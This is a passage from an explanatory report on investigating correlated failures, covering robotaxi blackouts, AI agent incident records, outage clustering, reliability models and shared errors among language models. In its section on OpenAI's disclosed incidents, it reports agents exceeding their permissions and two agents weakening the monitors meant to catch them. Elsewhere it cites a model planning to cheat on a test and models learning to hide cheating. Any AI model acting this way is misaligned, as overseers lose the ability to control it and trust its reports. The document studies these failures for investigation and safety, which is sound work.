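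The power cut was the trigger, and the confirmation rule was a latent condition. The shared staff were a coupling factor because they linked cars that might be miles apart. The event was partly a common-cause failure, because the dark traffic lights affected many cars directly. It was also partly a cascade, because each car's request lengthened the wait for the others.

Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request help less often, which increases T in the model. If the 400 cars drove for ten minutes between requests, the lasting queue would disappear. But each car would cross more dark intersections without a human check, so the change is safe only if most of the checks were unnecessary.

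### What 1,593 stops measure

The CPUC counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least 120 seconds and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo's cars had 1,593 of them in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., or almost two per car. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining cases, someone had to retrieve the car.

Waymo argues that this total does not indicate the company's effect on traffic. Some of the cars had stopped for other reasons, such as a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. Waymo adds that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. The objection is reasonable, since a car stuck in a jam caused by the power cut is not necessarily making the jam worse. A count from an ordinary Saturday would have helped show how many of the stops were unusual, but Waymo did not provide one.

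The 96% figure is also a poor measure of the effect on traffic, because it describes how the stops ended, not how long they lasted. A car that blocked an intersection for 40 minutes and then drove away would count toward the 96%. The definition implies only that the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours. The judge had asked how long the stoppages lasted before anyone took corrective action, and Waymo gave no durations in its answer.

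The city's evidence is more direct but less complete. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

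SFMTA acknowledges that it did not design its records to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that it is hard to separate that effect from the power cut's. Incidents could have risen from six to 42 partly because people stuck in a jam may be quicker to report a driverless car than an ordinary one. But staff were too busy to write down everything they saw. The ambulance delay is stronger evidence because the city can tie it to one car at one place and has the times of the calls about it.

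The two sides also disagree on how many times first responders had moved Waymo's cars. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city had documented at least four. Neither filing describes the cases in enough detail to match them.

The hotline had been slow before the December blackout. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it five times on one afternoon in June 2025 and spent a total of 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. An investigator who looked only at December might conclude that the blackout alone had overwhelmed Waymo's staff.

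At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo claimed that its stoppage data was confidential. Three weeks later it disclosed the totals voluntarily, but it reserved the right to keep similar data in its quarterly reports secret. The CPUC receives more detailed reports, which the city can't see. If the city had the time, place and length of each stop, it could match them with its records of delayed ambulances and buses. Those comparisons could settle much of the dispute over traffic. SFMTA has proposed reviewing the data with the companies.

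### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Outsiders know much less about a similar failure in China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's service, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that nobody was injured, though local media said some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours.

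The police's phrase, "system failure", fits most of the possible causes, including a lost network connection, a faulty software update and a safety check that all the cars failed. It is very unlikely that so many cars from one fleet broke down separately on one evening, but that shows only that the failures had something in common.

Most of the unofficial accounts attribute the failure to the network. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that a recorded message in one car cited a "network issue", and quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, as saying that a communication breakdown was more likely. In July a Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), stated as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that a safety rule had then made them stop where they were. These accounts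 agree, but they may all derive from what passengers heard from Baidu's cars and customer service that night.

In April, Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation, but no fuller official finding had appeared by early September. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. By then, regulators had frozen new licences and completed an industry-wide safety review. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), dated 5 September, reported that rides had resumed in some outer districts but Apollo Go had still not explained the failure.

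Baidu could narrow down the cause by making a few comparisons. If Apollo Go cars in other cities kept driving, the fault was probably specific to Wuhan. If other companies' vehicles on the same mobile network also lost their connections, the network would be the most likely cause. Apollo Go had hundreds of cars in Wuhan, so some may have kept driving, and Baidu could check how they differed from those that stopped.

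A draft national standard, completed in June, would require cars to handle a lost connection safely using only their onboard systems. The draft shows that regulators consider lost connections a serious risk, but it isn't a finding about what happened in Wuhan.

If the unofficial explanation is correct, cars in both cities followed a cautious rule that made them stop when they couldn't get something from a remote system that the whole fleet shared. In San Francisco it was a person's answer, and in Wuhan it would have been a working connection. Outsiders can at least assess the explanation for the San Francisco failure, because Waymo had to answer a regulator's questions in public and a city with its own records could challenge the answers.

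### Three classes of cause for AI agents

Companies that run AI agents also control most of the records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted the methods of aviation and other safety-critical fields into a framework for investigating these agents. It sorts causes into three classes:

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the code that links the model to its tools | A safety filter misses malicious text |
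| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information that the agent is given or finds | A user's request is ambiguous |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | A coding agent overlooks a function that already exists and writes a second one |

"Cognitive" describes the agent's observable behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. The classes can overlap, and one incident often involves all three, each of which suggests a different remedy. For example, if an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email, the email is a contextual factor, the filter that let it through is a system factor, and mistaking the text for the user's wishes is a cognitive error.

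System factors deserve particular attention in a coordinated failure because all copies of an agent may share them. Ezell and colleagues describe two chatbot cases from 2025. In April, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. In May, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In each case, a change at one company affected conversations with many users at about the same time.

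Agents, including those from different developers, can also fail alike because they share context. If many of them consult the same web page and it contains an error, they may all make the same mistake.

### Records that would reveal a shared cause

Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep three kinds of record. Activity logs hold everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it. System documentation includes the exact version and a log of recent changes. Tool records show what each tool did, what information it returned and any errors. For someone investigating many agents at once, five fields are especially useful:

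| Field | Shared cause that it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Model version | An update that changed every agent built on the model |
| Instructions | A faulty template that several companies copied |
| Tools and their versions | A service that returned wrong data to all its users |
| Retrieved text | A page or document that many agents read |
| Sampling settings | A setting that made unusual actions more frequent |

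Suppose purchasing agents at 12 companies all order 100 times too much copper on the same morning. If they run on models from four developers but read the same supplier's price list, the list is the most likely cause. If they read different lists but share a model that its developer updated overnight, the update is probably to blame. Without report fields for the model, its updates and the data each agent read, the 12 orders might look like unrelated mistakes. Investigators would also need the same fields from agents that ordered the right amount.

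Companies that do not want to share their instructions or documents could instead exchange digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a text. Matching fingerprints would show that two agents had read identical pages without revealing the contents. But a page that differed by one character would have a different fingerprint, so this method would miss near-copies.

Operators also have to keep logs until someone notices the failure. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers an arrangement under which the company normally stored nothing. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems with several AI components. Failures that produced wrong output without an error message took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared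 with 12 minutes for crashes.

In one of these incidents, a scheduled job replaced the model that indexed a company's documents but not the matching model that encoded users' questions. For nine days, until a user complained, the system retrieved irrelevant documents and wrote fluent answers from them. A version log for the model that wrote the answers would have shown no change, so the investigator needed the retrieved text or a record of changes to the indexing.

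### What incident registries can show

Most outsiders must rely on public reports. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records. Each record cites a source with a supporting quotation, marks unknown facts as unknown, and distinguishes real harm from a demonstration that harm was possible.

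The registry is useful for finding precedents and gaps in testing. In 92 of the records, an AI system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. The researchers also examined a well-known set of 1,054 security tests for agents and found that every test involved an attacker. An agent could therefore pass them all and still delete a database by mistake.

The registry can't show how often agents fail, because it doesn't count those that worked normally. The proportions in it also depend on who publishes. In 336 of the records, an agent built on generative AI took the action itself, and 24% of these involved real harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the figure to 40%. Harm appears in 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those for assistants. But most of the assistant records come from researchers who reported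 or demonstrated a flaw before it hurt anyone, so the difference is weak evidence that autonomy makes agents more dangerous.

A more serious limitation for studying coordinated failures is that each event gets one record, whether it involved one agent or a thousand. The field for an agent's tool access is empty in all 487 records, so investigators cannot use it to look for a shared tool. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how serious the problem looks.

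The research group METR, which evaluates AI models, has a smaller catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it concealed. Since the catalogue includes only failures, it can't show which models or settings are safer.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce the action

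A rerun is less reliable for an AI agent than for a trading program because a language model's output can vary between runs. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software typically picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The sampling settings control how often it picks less likely pieces. A different early choice can lead the agent to a different plan, and small numerical differences between servers can change the outcome even when the settings are the same.

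Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of taking a harmful action in a given situation. If an investigator reruns the situation 50 times, there is a 36% chance that the action never appears. The investigator needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if 10,000 copies face the same situation on the same morning, about 200 will take the action. So a tendency too rare for an operator to notice in a small test can produce a coordinated failure in a large fleet.

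A single rerun in which the failure does not recur proves almost nothing, so comparing rates is better. An investigator who suspects that a web page led an agent to take a harmful action might run the agent 1,000 times with the page and 1,000 times without it. If the agent takes the action 20 times with the page and twice without it, the page clearly contributed, even though it rarely caused the action.

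The investigator also has to recreate the original conditions. The developer may have retired that version of the model, and the web page and the state of the tools may have changed. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports record the exact version and run settings, and that investigators of severe incidents get secure access to the model and the code around it.

### Why an agent's stated reasons may be wrong

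Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can be valuable evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a case where a model's written reasoning showed it planning to cheat on a test. But they also cite 2023 research which found that such text does not always reflect what determined the answer. For example, an agent might copy a wrong account number from a web page but write that it took the number from the customer's file.

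Training can make the problem worse. Another study they cite found that when developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, it could learn to hide its intention and still cheat.

When AI agents log unrelated reasons for the same action, this is weaker evidence of coincidence than it would be for trading programs. Fifty agents may give fifty different reasons and still share a cause that none of them mentions. The investigator can test each stated reason by removing what the agent cited and checking whether the action becomes less frequent.

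### OpenAI's 19 incidents

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents had gone beyond what they were permitted to do. Outsiders learned of some of these incidents late. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed one, involving a wiki, only after Reuters broke the story. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

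OpenAI then adopted its own framework and published the first six reports under it (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more in October. OpenAI had rated two of those four critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By then its reporting page listed 19 incidents, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian summary of Fortune's reporting.

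The 19 incidents could have had separate causes, such as a wrongly set permission in one case and a vague instruction in another, or several models could share a tendency to overstep. The dates are a reason to suspect something in common. The incidents ran from January to 6 October, but most took place in May or June. If they had been spread evenly, only about four would have fallen in those two months.

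Training is one possible shared factor. OpenAI says that in May and June it began training several new research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model's behaviour changes according to the scores its attempts receive. If the scoring mistakenly rewarded overstepping, several models could have learned to overstep.

The cluster could have less worrying explanations. OpenAI may have run many more agents in May and June, which would increase the number of incidents even if the rate stayed the same. It may also have searched the records from those months more thoroughly than the rest. To rule out both, an investigator would need to know the number of runs for each model in each month and search the records of all the runs in the same way.

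An investigator could also mistake the effects of a shared environment for a shared tendency. If the agents all worked on a system with the same badly set permissions, different models might overstep in similar ways. The investigator could move the same models to a correctly configured system and put models with different training on the original one. Training is the likelier cause if the original models still overstep, and the permissions are if the differently trained models overstep instead. The investigator would also need to check whether the agents could read one another's output, because one agent's behaviour might then have spread to the rest.

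Repairs also help investigators tell whether the faults are separate or come from a shared tendency. If they are separate, fixing one should stop that kind of incident and have little effect on the others. A shared tendency should keep causing new kinds of incidents, on tasks unlike the original ones, until the developer changes the training.

In October OpenAI faced a narrower version of this problem, after agents on two internal coding tasks weakened the monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI was assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. The alternative explanation, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*, was that the models had followed instructions overzealously.

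A controlled test could separate these explanations by independently varying how loosely the instructions are worded and whether overstepping would affect monitoring. If the agents are overzealous, they should overstep more often when the wording is loose, whether or not monitoring is involved. If they tend to avoid monitoring, they should overstep more often when it is involved, even if the instructions are precise. Both effects could appear at once. When OpenAI published the two cases, it said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

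## Measuring how often similar systems fail together

Most of OpenAI's incidents fell in May and June, but unrelated events also cluster by chance. To judge whether a shared cause is needed to explain a cluster, an investigator has to know how many clusters chance alone would produce. Knowing how often similar systems have failed together before also helps.

### How often chance produces a cluster

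Suppose major computer outages happen twice a week on average and are independent of one another. The number in a given week then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events:

P(n outages) = e⁻² × 2ⁿ / n!

The probabilities of zero to four outages total 94.7%, which leaves about 5% for five or more. An average year would therefore have nearly three weeks with at least five outages even if the outages were unrelated.

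That calculation uses calendar weeks, but people who have just experienced several outages tend to choose the seven days that contain them. In a given fortnight, the probability that one of the two calendar weeks has five or more outages is about 10%, but the probability that some run of seven days does is about 18%. Analysts can also decide after the outages how large an outage has to be and which industries to include. Each choice makes it more likely that a chance result will look significant.

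### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email failed in dozens of countries, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, and several other large organisations had trouble. Senator Josh Hawley, quoted in The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, said that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in history. The government and five of the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the failures or of a cyberattack, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

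Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, listed nine incidents and what the organisations had disclosed about each. With some detail from later accounts, the stated causes were:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A defect from July, exposed when traffic moved to servers short of capacity |
| 13 November | FAA | A new router that apparently flooded the network |
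| 13 November | Workday | Backup systems that wrote to live databases |
| 13 November | Anthropic | None published |
| 16 November | United Airlines | None published |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A security patch |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | None published |

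The best public base rate for large outages comes from Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that Downdetector records a little more than one large outage a week, defined as more than 50,000 US complaints about one company in a day. It recorded four in the week Gioino describes, and Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, called the timing "a bit of a coincidence". If outages were independent and averaged 1.2 a week, a week with four or more would occur nearly twice a year.

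Downdetector's figures also suggest that large outages are not fully independent. Two other weeks in the past year, one of them at Christmas, had more than four large outages. If outages were independent and averaged 1.2 a week, such a week would occur about once every two and a half years, and the probability of two or more such weeks in one year would be about 6%. This is weak evidence, but heavy use at Christmas could plausibly strain many services at once.

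TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) reports a more alarming result from Rohit Krishnan of the Wharton School, who found that this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. Both results can be right if they measure severity differently, since Downdetector's count gives an outage with four million complaints the same weight as one with 60,000. Krishnan's finding would be stronger evidence against chance if he had chosen his measure before the outages, because every 13-year record has a worst week and people are most likely to check for one just after a bad week.

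Complaint counts can also make one failure look like several. When Microsoft's email stopped working, complaints about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level. Kehoe, in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, thinks that messages to Outlook users bounced back and the senders blamed their own service. An analyst who counted the Gmail complaints as a second outage would have wrongly recorded the two services as failing together.

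Some of the outages may still be indirectly linked. AI tools are finding software flaws much faster than before, and Microsoft's November security release fixed 1,235 of them, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Installing a fix without full testing may break an organisation's systems, but waiting gives attackers more time. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to a patch for PHP, a programming language in which AI had recently helped to find serious flaws. Hochstein found that reports explicitly tied only this incident, out of the nine, to such a patch. Microsoft has not said what its summer change was for, so the true number could be higher.

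Hurried patching would raise the rate of outages without any outage setting off another. Suppose the average is still two a week, but the rate is one in half of all weeks and three in the other half, when many organisations are installing patches. The expected number of weeks with five or more outages is then 4.9 a year, compared with 2.7 if the rate is constant. Investigators would need many months of data to detect this difference. If hurried patching is causing outages, they should become more frequent after large releases of patches, especially at organisations that install them quickly. Downdetector's data doesn't yet show such a rise. Large outages have become rarer since about 2022, and the 30 days to mid-November had a typical number because October was quiet. But the surge in patches is recent, and Downdetector's data comes from users' complaints, which don't show what caused an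 outage.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers needed to predict joint failures that were too rare for any one plant to observe. Their safety systems had backup pumps, valves and generators, and multiplying the separate failure rates gave reassuringly small numbers. In 1975 the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple correction, now called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share b of each part's failures comes from causes that disable all the similar parts at once, such as a flood or a mistaken maintenance instruction. The remaining failures strike each part separately. If a part fails with probability q when the plant needs it, two parts fail together with probability of about

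bq + ((1 − b)q)²

With q = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the probability of joint failure is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108, compared with 0.0001 under independence. Although only a tenth of each part's failures have a shared cause, joint failure is almost eleven times as likely, and shared causes account for about 93% of joint failures.

The formula can also be used to compare remedies. Adding a third identical pump would reduce the probability of losing them all only slightly, from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because the shared causes would disable it too. With two pumps, halving b, for instance by having different crews maintain them on different days, would reduce the probability of losing both to 0.00059.

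Because joint failures are so rare, analysts estimate b from records pooled across many plants. For pairs of parts, if n₁ is the number of single failures and n₂ the number of events in which a shared cause disabled both,

b = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

Suppose the records of 100 plants contain 180 failures of a single pump and ten shared-cause events that each disabled a pair. The shared-cause events account for 20 of the 200 pump failures, so b is 0.1. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only ten events. A long-run average of anywhere from about 5 to 18 events could easily have produced ten, so b might be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.17.

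Estimates of b also depend on judgement. If two pumps fail a week apart with similar wear, an analyst might count this as half a shared event. Operators are more likely to overlook a single failure than a double one, and each one missing from the records raises the estimate of b. Pooling data from different plants assumes that the plants are alike, so analysts often leave out events that could not happen at the plant they are studying. Later versions of the model drop Fleming's assumption that a shared cause disables every part, and estimate separate shares for causes that disable two, three or more.

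Nobody has a comparable pool of records for AI agents. The public registries of agent incidents can't supply q, n₁ or n₂.

### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Fleming's model measures how much of the failure is shared but doesn't explain why. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee proposed that programs written by people who had never met can fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

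Let t(x) be the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that competent programmers might write for a task fails on input x. This probability is close to zero for an easy input and close to one for an input that most programmers would mishandle. A randomly chosen program fails in use with probability E[t], the average of t(x) over all the inputs that arise.

Now choose two programs independently. On a given input x, the probability that both fail is t(x) × t(x), because the choice of the first has no effect on the choice of the second. Averaged over all inputs,

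P(both fail) = E[t²]

The variance of t measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. By definition,

Var(t) = E[t²] − (E[t])²

and therefore

P(both fail) = (E[t])² + Var(t)

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence would predict. A variance can't be negative, so on average two such programs fail together at least that often, and more often unless every input is equally hard. This holds even if the programmers never talked, copied each other or shared a teacher. In Reichenbach's terms, the input is the common cause, and it screens off one program's failure from the other's. The same arithmetic applied to the outages, which bunched more when some weeks were riskier than others.

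If 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail and the rest cause no failures, a randomly chosen program fails on an average of 0.5% of inputs. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on an average of 0.25% of inputs (0.01 × 0.5²), which is 100 times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent. When one program fails on an input, the other has a 50% chance of failing on it too.

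Voting doesn't help in this example. If an operator runs three programs and accepts the majority answer, at least two fail on half of the hard inputs, so the vote is also wrong 0.5% of the time. If more than half of all programs failed on each hard input, the vote would be wrong more often than a single program.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the result to programs written by different methods. If programs written by method A tend to fail on different inputs from those written by method B, two programs, one from each method, can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the two sets of inputs don't overlap at all, the programs never fail together. Whether an operator's programs tend to fail on different inputs therefore matters more than how many programs there are.

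### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether the versions in N-version programming fail independently. In this method, separate teams write several versions of a program and a vote decides the output. Its advocates expected independent failures, and engineers had already put two-version systems into the Airbus A310 and Swedish railway signals.

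Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

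Of the 27 versions, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on some of these, eight failed at once. If the versions had failed independently, fewer than 200 inputs would have been expected to cause joint failures.

The sharpest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the versions were accepted. They thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few for safety-critical software. They also cited a UCLA study of six versions in which only two of the 82 faults found before acceptance were identical.

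In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a better record than UCLA's experiments had published. The programmers had done their own testing before the 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as many had in their experiment. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested statistically whether versions failed independently. A NASA-led project, whose researchers included one of the critics, John Kelly, had run such a test on 20 versions written under a process close to UCLA's, and it also rejected independence.

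The reply is convincing on independence. It doesn't refute the claim that a stricter process would reduce the number of shared failures, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that nobody had the data to decide whether it would. They limited their own conclusion to the program they had studied.

One of the critics, Mark Joseph, also objected that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the failing versions agree on it. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has still failed to provide its service. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. The Swedish signals turned red when their two programs disagreed, so different wrong answers did no harm, but an interceptor that does nothing may be useless.

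Voting still helped considerably. Groups of three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs, roughly one eighteenth of the rate for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been more than 20 times lower still, so an engineer who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the system's safety.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when the required reliability is very high. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in ten billion runs. A tester would need tens of billions of runs to check that rate.

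### AI agents repeat the experiment

Forty years later, for *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When run on a million inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

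Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification requires each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

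Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so the vote protected mainly against that program. About 32% of the groups still failed on some inputs, and those groups averaged about 416 failures each. A vote would produce this result if two of the three programs shared one mistake and outvoted the third every time.

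Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered far more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages. For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 5 of 10 tests and another fails 4, chance alone would give them 5 × 4 / 10 = 2 shared failures on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, rising to 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

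A vote among five programs raised the proportion of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the share was only 24%. Changing the wording of the request made almost no difference. Asking one model for five solutions in five different wordings therefore gives much less protection than using five programs that fail independently.

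### When different models give the same wrong answer

Two programs can fail the same test with different outputs, so a stricter measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated this for every pair among 71 models that had answered 14,042 questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

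A measure based only on errors keeps shared correct answers from inflating the agreement between models. Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

Later measurements show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors are a large part of the reason the vote did worse, because it can't correct a mistake that most of the models make.

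Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For three forecasters of equal skill whose errors have correlation r, averaging their predictions multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + 2r) / 3

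When models' errors correlate at r = 0.77, averaging three models' forecasts instead of using one removes only 15% of the error variance, compared with 67% for three independent forecasters. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation between people's errors, based on earlier research. Part of such a correlation comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, even if they share no bias. The comparison with people is therefore fair only if both groups' questions were about equally unpredictable.

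### Supplier, training data and accuracy

Kim and colleagues also examined why some pairs of models agree more than others. In the larger set, pairs from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same underlying architecture about 8 points more often. In the smaller set, sharing a company added only 2 points. These effects are small compared with the overall level of agreement, so buying models from different suppliers reduces that agreement only slightly.

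Two models in the smaller set, one from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. When two products agree this closely, an investigator has good reason to ask whether they contain the same model. If they do, customers who thought they had a backup from another supplier might not have one.

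Shared training data could explain why models from different companies make the same errors, since developers use much of the same public text, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Models from one company share data, training methods and often staff, so the effects of these factors are again confounded. To separate them, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on data with different amounts of overlap. The coding agents also worked from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson's students made correlated mistakes without shared training data, so the difficulty of the task accounts for some of the agreement.

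The effect of rising accuracy is less certain. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after controlling for company and architecture. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A strong model may fail fewer of the tests that weak models fail, and still choose the same wrong answer as another strong model on the questions they both get wrong.

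Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of Kim and colleagues' result. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, and good models usually give the true answer to those questions. The faulty key then accounts for a tenth of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 30% of questions, but half the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 6%. Because good models would usually agree with each other on the miskeyed questions, measured agreement would rise with accuracy even if genuine mistakes did not become more alike. Checking the key on the questions where the best models agree would show how much of the effect is real.

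Shared errors can add up to harm that no single user of a model would notice. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Not all of the 20% is error, because some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and good independent recruiters would have rejected them too.

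### From an average to a single event

Suppose two purchasing agents, built on models from different companies, order the same wrong part on the same day. The 60% figure from Kim and colleagues makes the match less surprising, but it doesn't show whether the error came from training, from a shared catalogue or from one agent copying the other. A correlation is also symmetric, so the investigator still needs the agents' logs to find out which agent made the error first.

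Investigators can use an average to decide where to look first. In the pump example, shared causes account for 93% of joint failures, so an engineer who finds both pumps stopped should start with what they have in common. But the other 7% are coincidences, and the 93% applies only if this plant resembles the ones in the pool. The figures for AI models have the same limitation. They come from exam questions and programming contests, and agents that buy parts may struggle with quite different inputs. The figures also don't show how much damage a shared error will do. That depends on how the agents affect one another, which researchers study in simulated markets.

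A low correlation in past records doesn't rule out a shared weakness. Before 19 July 2024, Windows machines with CrowdStrike's sensor presumably crashed for mostly unrelated reasons, so an analyst who measured that spring how often they crashed together would have found a low correlation. But the mismatch that later crashed millions of them had been in the sensor since February.

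## Simulated replays and market experiments

To study how automated traders affect one another, researchers build an artificial market, let simulated traders buy and sell in it, and change one thing at a time. An investigator can use the same method to ask how a real crash would have gone without one of its suspected causes.

### How a counterfactual replay works

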